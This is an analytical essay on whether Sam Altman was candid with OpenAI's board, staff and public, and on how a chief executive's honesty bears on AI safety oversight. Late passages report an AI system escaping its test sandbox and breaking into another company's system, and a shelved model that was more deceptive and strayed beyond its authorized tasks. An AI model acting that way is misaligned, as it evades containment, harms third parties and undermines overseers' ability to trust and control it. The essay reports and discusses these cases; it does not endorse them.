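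Altman's signature proves that he approved papers containing the power to take back equity, but not that he read the relevant passages, since chief executives sign many long legal documents. He also did not sign the letters that threatened to use this power. His denial could therefore be true, if "this" meant the way his staff were using the provision. But it is harder to believe than it was before the papers came out, because three of his senior colleagues had put their names to the practice and it concerned the equity of people who had worked for him.

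Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, drew a harsher conclusion. In a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, after he had moved to Anthropic, Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about how much he knew of the agreements and how involved he was in them. Markov gave a first-hand account of what Altman told the staff, but he could only infer what Altman knew at the time.

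Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise not to criticize the company, except where the promise was mutual. The speed of the reversal counts in Altman's favor, though it came only after the practice was public. The company's statement that it had never taken anyone's equity is a weaker defense, because if the threat kept people quiet, the company had no need to carry it out.

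Concern about what OpenAI's staff can safely disclose has continued. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats sent Altman a letter asking him to protect whistleblowers and pressing the company about safety researchers it had fired, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

### The Senate answer about equity

The documents are more favorable to Altman on his 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed his indirect interest through Y Combinator that year, although Tech Brew reported it as though it had only come to light at the trial. By the time of the dismissal, OpenAI stated on its public web page about its structure that Altman did not hold equity directly, and that his only interest was through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment before he worked at OpenAI full-time.

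Someone trying to hide the stake would be very unlikely to have left it on the company's website. Altman's answer to the Senate was still incomplete, and he could have written to the committee afterwards to add the missing fact. But this is a much weaker example of a lack of candor than the exit agreements, which the people who signed them could not discuss.

### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

At the end of the trial, Musk's side attacked Altman's credibility, and OpenAI's lawyer told the jurors to ask themselves "Who's telling the truth?", according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* (2024). On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims, so they never had to decide who was telling the truth. They answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, The Decoder (2026) reported.

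Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory jury's verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk therefore failed to get Altman removed from the board, but the court did not clear Altman of dishonesty.

A ruling on the merits might not have settled that question either. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), the jurors would have had to decide whether Altman's and Brockman's early communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, whether the two men later violated it, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. What Altman told his directors about safety reviews in 2022 and 2023 came up because it bore on his credibility and fitness to lead, so a jury could have found him untrustworthy and still decided that no charitable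 trust existed.

The jury's finding that Musk sued too late counts against his claim that he was the victim of a long deception. OpenAI argued that he had always known it might not remain a nonprofit. Jurors who find that someone sued too late generally believe he knew, or should have known, what was going on years earlier. The finding helps OpenAI a little against Musk, but it has no bearing on what the directors knew, since their complaints concern other statements to other people.

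Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle. She said that whether the deadline had passed was a question of fact, and that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of that kind. No decision on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. If Musk won, the most likely result would be further proceedings about the charity and its money.

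### The official inquiries

The trial also drew the attention of politicians, who have focused much more on Altman's investments than on what he told the board about safety. On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether nonprofits' money was inflating the value of companies in which their executives held stakes. His main example was Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million in 2021. According to the Wall Street Journal, Altman had proposed that OpenAI put in roughly $500 million more, at a price that would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold to about $35 billion. Some OpenAI employees reportedly avoided an internal discussion channel about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court.

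Comer also mentioned the disclosure at trial that Brockman held stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a share of Altman's family fund. This bears on oversight because Brockman had chaired the board that supervised Altman. Comer requested, by 22 May, a briefing on the audit committee that reviews such conflicts and documents going back to 2015. His letter contains questions and press reports but no findings.

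Comer, quoting the Journal, attributed the dismissal to how little the directors knew about Altman's personal investments, which is a narrower explanation than the directors' own. By early December 2026 the committee had announced no outcome. Robert Garcia, its senior Democrat, is expected to become chairman in the next Congress, according to CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump* (2026). He sent his first letters in preparation for the job to people around the president, so OpenAI may not be a high priority for him.

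A much larger group of state attorneys general has the power to obtain internal documents. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 led by Letitia James of New York served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe*. The coalition is investigating how the company's products affect users, including its advertising, treatment of minors and safety policies. It is not investigating Altman's honesty with his directors, but records about safety policies could be relevant to that question.

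Ten Republican attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, had already written to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, on 12 May. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings with special care before any stock market listing, because their states' pension funds might buy the shares. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reported that OpenAI did not immediately comment.

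The SEC is free to ignore such a letter, and no public response was known as of December 2026. Regardless of the SEC's response, if OpenAI listed its shares, American securities law would require the company to disclose significant dealings with its executives and directors, and would make it liable for material misstatements and omissions. A legal duty of candor toward investors would then cover Altman's financial conflicts, but what he tells the board about safety reviews would mostly remain between him and the directors.

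## How a chief executive's candor could affect safety

Suppose Altman did tell his directors that the DSB had approved three GPT-4 enhancements when it had approved only one. This would put people in danger only if the directors believed him without checking, they would otherwise have stepped in, and the enhancements were harmful. Similar conditions apply when a company misleads the public or its own staff, and the evidence is different for each audience.

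### What the board does not hear about

Directors can delay a release, demand more tests or replace the chief executive, but they can only act on what they know. If the chief executive tells them that a model has passed its review, or does not need one, they have little reason to ask more questions. The company then releases the model without anyone outside management having judged the risk, even though a charity's board is formally in charge.

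This is why David Schizer, the expert on nonprofits, thought a board cannot accept being misled about a safety review, even if the model proves safe. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he said that safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission and that it would be just as unacceptable for Altman to give the board incomplete or unreliable information. His opinion assumed Musk's account of the GPT-4 Turbo release, but Murati's testimony contradicts part of that account.

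OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand the technology to say what a nonprofit board is responsible for, which seems right.

His principle doesn't depend on the disputed facts. Directors have to decide before anyone knows how a model will behave, so a board that objects only to deceptions that end badly will object too late. Misreporting one approval also harms other decisions, because directors who discover it can't tell which earlier reports to believe. They must either recheck everything, which part-time directors with no staff can hardly do, or keep relying on someone they no longer trust. McCauley testified that the board had reached that point: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

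Still, a chief executive's candor only gives the board a chance to intervene. The board also needs the power to enforce its decision, and OpenAI's board could not enforce its dismissal of Altman in November 2023.

### Promises that outsiders cannot check

Lawmakers, customers and job applicants know much less about an AI company than its directors do. When the company promises to address a danger, some of these outsiders will worry less about it and press less hard for rules. If the company then breaks its promise, they will have eased that pressure and gotten nothing in return.

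OpenAI made such a promise in July 2023, when it set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. (Compute is processing power, mostly in the form of specialized chips.)

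Less than a year later, the team no longer existed. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI's leaders gave it far less in the regular quarterly budget and routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, in which Sutskever had taken part. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. All of them spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or equity, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

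In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honor the pledge. OpenAI replied that it would and that the 20 percent was for safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. Altman wrote that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company".

This reply is partly fair. The 2023 announcement called the new team the company's "chief basic research bet" but added that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the compute was never reserved for one team. But the pledge was for superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety. The announcement listed work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT separately. If that work counts toward the 20 percent, the promise is much easier to keep.

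The amount is just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or a percent or two at first and most of it at the end. On the most natural reading, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. That is a fixed amount, averaging 5 percent of the 2023 total per year, and it becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company acquires more chips. Altman's later post left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could easily take it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

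On that reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver, and nobody can yet show that it broke its promise. Its conduct is still a poor example of integrity, in the sense of doing what one has said. The company immediately won credit for the promise, but it refused requests from the team it had announced at the same time and published no figures that would let anyone check its progress. Altman isn't solely responsible, because Murati took part in the refusals.

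### Staff who stop speaking up

The people who build and test a model often notice a problem before any executive does. If their leaders praise safety but reward speed, they may conclude that raising problems is pointless or bad for their careers. Researchers who study accidents at work call the perceived match between a leader's words and deeds "behavioral integrity" and have tested its effects on nurses.

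Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, surveyed 54 nursing teams. Each team had a head nurse and at least three nurses, who filled in anonymous paper questionnaires, according to Infection Control Today. In teams whose nurses thought the head nurse acted on what he or she said about safety, safety had a higher priority and members felt freer to admit mistakes. Teams that gave safety higher priority reported fewer treatment errors to the head nurse, while teams whose members felt freer to admit mistakes reported more. A low number of reports can therefore mean that a team is careful or that its nurses are afraid to report errors.

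In *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care*, Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues avoided this difficulty by asking nurses how often they had been injured at work and whether they had told the hospital. They surveyed 658 nurses in four hospitals in the American Midwest three times, six months apart. On average, nurses had reported between 60 and 71 percent of their injuries. Those who rated their head nurse's integrity on safety higher in the first survey had fewer and less severe injuries a year later, and reported a slightly larger share of them. The correlations were weak, at −0.19 for the number of injuries, −0.21 for their severity and 0.09 for the share reported, where 1 or −1 is a perfect correlation. In the statistical model that fitted best, integrity had its effect through nurses taking fewer shortcuts around safety procedures and being less afraid to speak to their supervisor.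 A model in which injuries came first and lowered nurses' opinion of their supervisor fitted badly.

The nurses supplied all the data themselves, and nurses who like their boss may remember the year more favorably. To protect confidentiality, Halbesleben and colleagues did not record which nurses shared a head nurse. There were only about 50 head nurses, so the 658 answers contain less information than 658 independent answers would.

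Other research links feeling safe to speak more strongly with reporting than with actual safety. In *Transformational Leadership and the Reporting of Patient Safety Events Among Emergency Nurses* (2026), nurses who felt safe to speak were considerably more likely to report safety events, with a correlation of 0.51. But in a 2025 review, *Psychological safety and patient safety*, only five of nine studies found a significant relationship with patients' safety, and the reviewers qualified all five findings.

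These results apply only loosely to a chief executive. A head nurse works near the people doing the rating, whereas most of OpenAI's staff know Altman through his announcements and his decisions about money and chips. Needlestick injuries are also common enough to count, unlike AI catastrophes. But a chief executive can make it impossible for any supervisor below to keep a promise. Halbesleben and colleagues note that a supervisor may have to promote safety without being able to follow through. Leike was in much the same position. His team had a well-known promise of compute, but he wrote on leaving that it was "sometimes" struggling to get any. The exit agreements gave staff a further reason to keep quiet. A chief executive's integrity probably affects reporting in the same direction as a head nurse's, but there is no good basis for estimating by how much.

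### Objections

A company's circumstances may matter far more than its leader's character. Training large models is very expensive, investors want a return, and a company that slows down may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money for safe and powerful AI. Even a completely honest successor would need to raise that money and compete with the same rivals.

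Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion in their Economist article of May 2024. They had helped dismiss Altman for lack of candor, but instead of simply asking for a more candid chief executive, they argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments need to regulate AI companies.

One person's honesty is probably not enough to ensure safety. But outside rules make a chief executive's candor more important, because regulators, like boards, get much of their information from the company, and a false report can mislead both. Competition tempts every chief executive to hide bad news, and some will resist that temptation better than others.

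Murati testified that her criticism was "completely management related", which weakens the case for citing her as a witness on safety. She did not testify that any model was dangerous, and people also complain of chaos and mixed messages at companies that make nothing hazardous. However, deciding which models go to the DSB is also a management task. If Altman gave her false information about that, her complaint concerned both management and safety.

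Nobody has publicly traced any harm to the statements in dispute, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo caused a catastrophe after its release. This is evidence that any effect on safety was small with the models of 2022 and 2023, but it is less reassuring about later ones. Hospitals try to collect reports of near misses, errors that someone catches before they hurt a patient, because these are more common than errors that cause harm and hospitals can learn from them without a patient being hurt. Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo, if correct, describes a near miss in the review process, because she caught the false information before OpenAI skipped the model's review.

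The models have also become more capable of causing trouble. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used to contain it during a test, and had broken into another company's system. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman called the escape the company's biggest wake-up call and argued that AI companies should be more open about serious accidents. No public evidence links the escape to a false statement by him. But Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI for the logs and did not get them. In a letter published by Representative Casar's office (2026), he called the company's response "insufficient". OpenAI may have had good reason to withhold the logs, since they could help attackers, but without them Casar had to rely on the company's account of what had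 gone wrong.

Finally, removing Altman might not have produced a more candid leader. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever, who had recommended Altman's dismissal, said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing such a person will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought it very hard, though not impossible, for anyone who might be called a saint to get that far.

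But people do choose between politicians partly on whether they lie, and they also rely on courts, auditors and a free press. A successor who knew that the board had removed someone for misleading it would have had a reason to be careful. Because Altman returned within the week, future chief executives could instead conclude that such a removal might not last.

### Checks in place of trust

If candid leaders are scarce, arrangements that work without them would help. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also forbids the largest developers to misstate whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum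 for OpenAI, and the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The duty falls on the company, so it is doubtful that it would cover what a chief executive tells the company's own directors in private. Another provision could help the directors more. It requires large developers to give employees who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share these reports with directors at least once a quarter. This gives the board a source of information besides the chief executive, if employees are willing to report.

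Outside inspectors are another possible source of information. On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organizations that would work inside the company. They can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

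The access is narrower than Altman promised. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access", to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but he too concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment, and he hoped it would lead to fuller access.

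The limits matter because inspectors who see only a finished model can miss a lot. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a final version could not have caught problems like July's escape, which arose much earlier in development. Even so, outsiders can check the pilot more easily than the compute pledge. Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and Transluce published its conditions too, so outsiders could compare Altman's promise with the actual terms after two months. They still cannot do that for the compute pledge after more than three years.

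OpenAI has also held back a model because of its own tests. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. Two weeks before the news broke, Altman had told Fortune that OpenAI must be willing to hold back its most powerful systems until it could make a convincing case that they were safe. The company did what he had said it should, at some commercial cost, and his critics should give him credit for that.

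The decision is weaker evidence that checks can replace trust, because OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and decided what to disclose. An outsider can see that the process stopped one model, but not whether it passed another that should have failed. To find out, the assessors would need to see the tests of models that OpenAI releases and be free to publish unfavorable findings.

### Deciding whether to work there

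People considering a job at OpenAI have to judge its leaders with less information than the directors had. Several people who worked on safety there left. Leike resigned in May 2024 over priorities and resources, writing that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, gave a reason closer to the directors' own when he told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Neither man accused Altman of a particular lie in these statements. Rosie Campbell left at the end of 2024 because OpenAI was dissolving her team and she saw no other role there where she could do the same work.

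Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of AI had left by August 2024. The number alone is little evidence of why they left. John Schulman, a co-founder who left for Anthropic that month, wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving.

The departures led to a dispute about whether others should take the vacant jobs. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, listed some OpenAI positions on its job board. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours should remove them, citing the exit agreements among other things. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings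 to information security and direct safety work, and it kept those.

Barnes's distinction is sensible up to a point. Someone who secures a model against theft does useful work even under a chief executive who can't be trusted, and if everyone who worries about safety stays away, people who worry less will make the decisions. Leike resigned without telling his colleagues to do the same. He ended his resignation posts by telling them that they could bring about the cultural change OpenAI needed, and added, "I am counting on you" (quoted in Goldman, 2024).

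Leike's own experience is the best argument on the other side. OpenAI had publicly pledged chips to his team, and a co-founder of the company led it, but the team still could not get them. Kahn's sources said that after Sutskever left, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for the chips. An applicant might therefore ask who controls the resources for the job, whether employees can raise concerns with the directors without going through the chief executive, and what departing employees may say in public.
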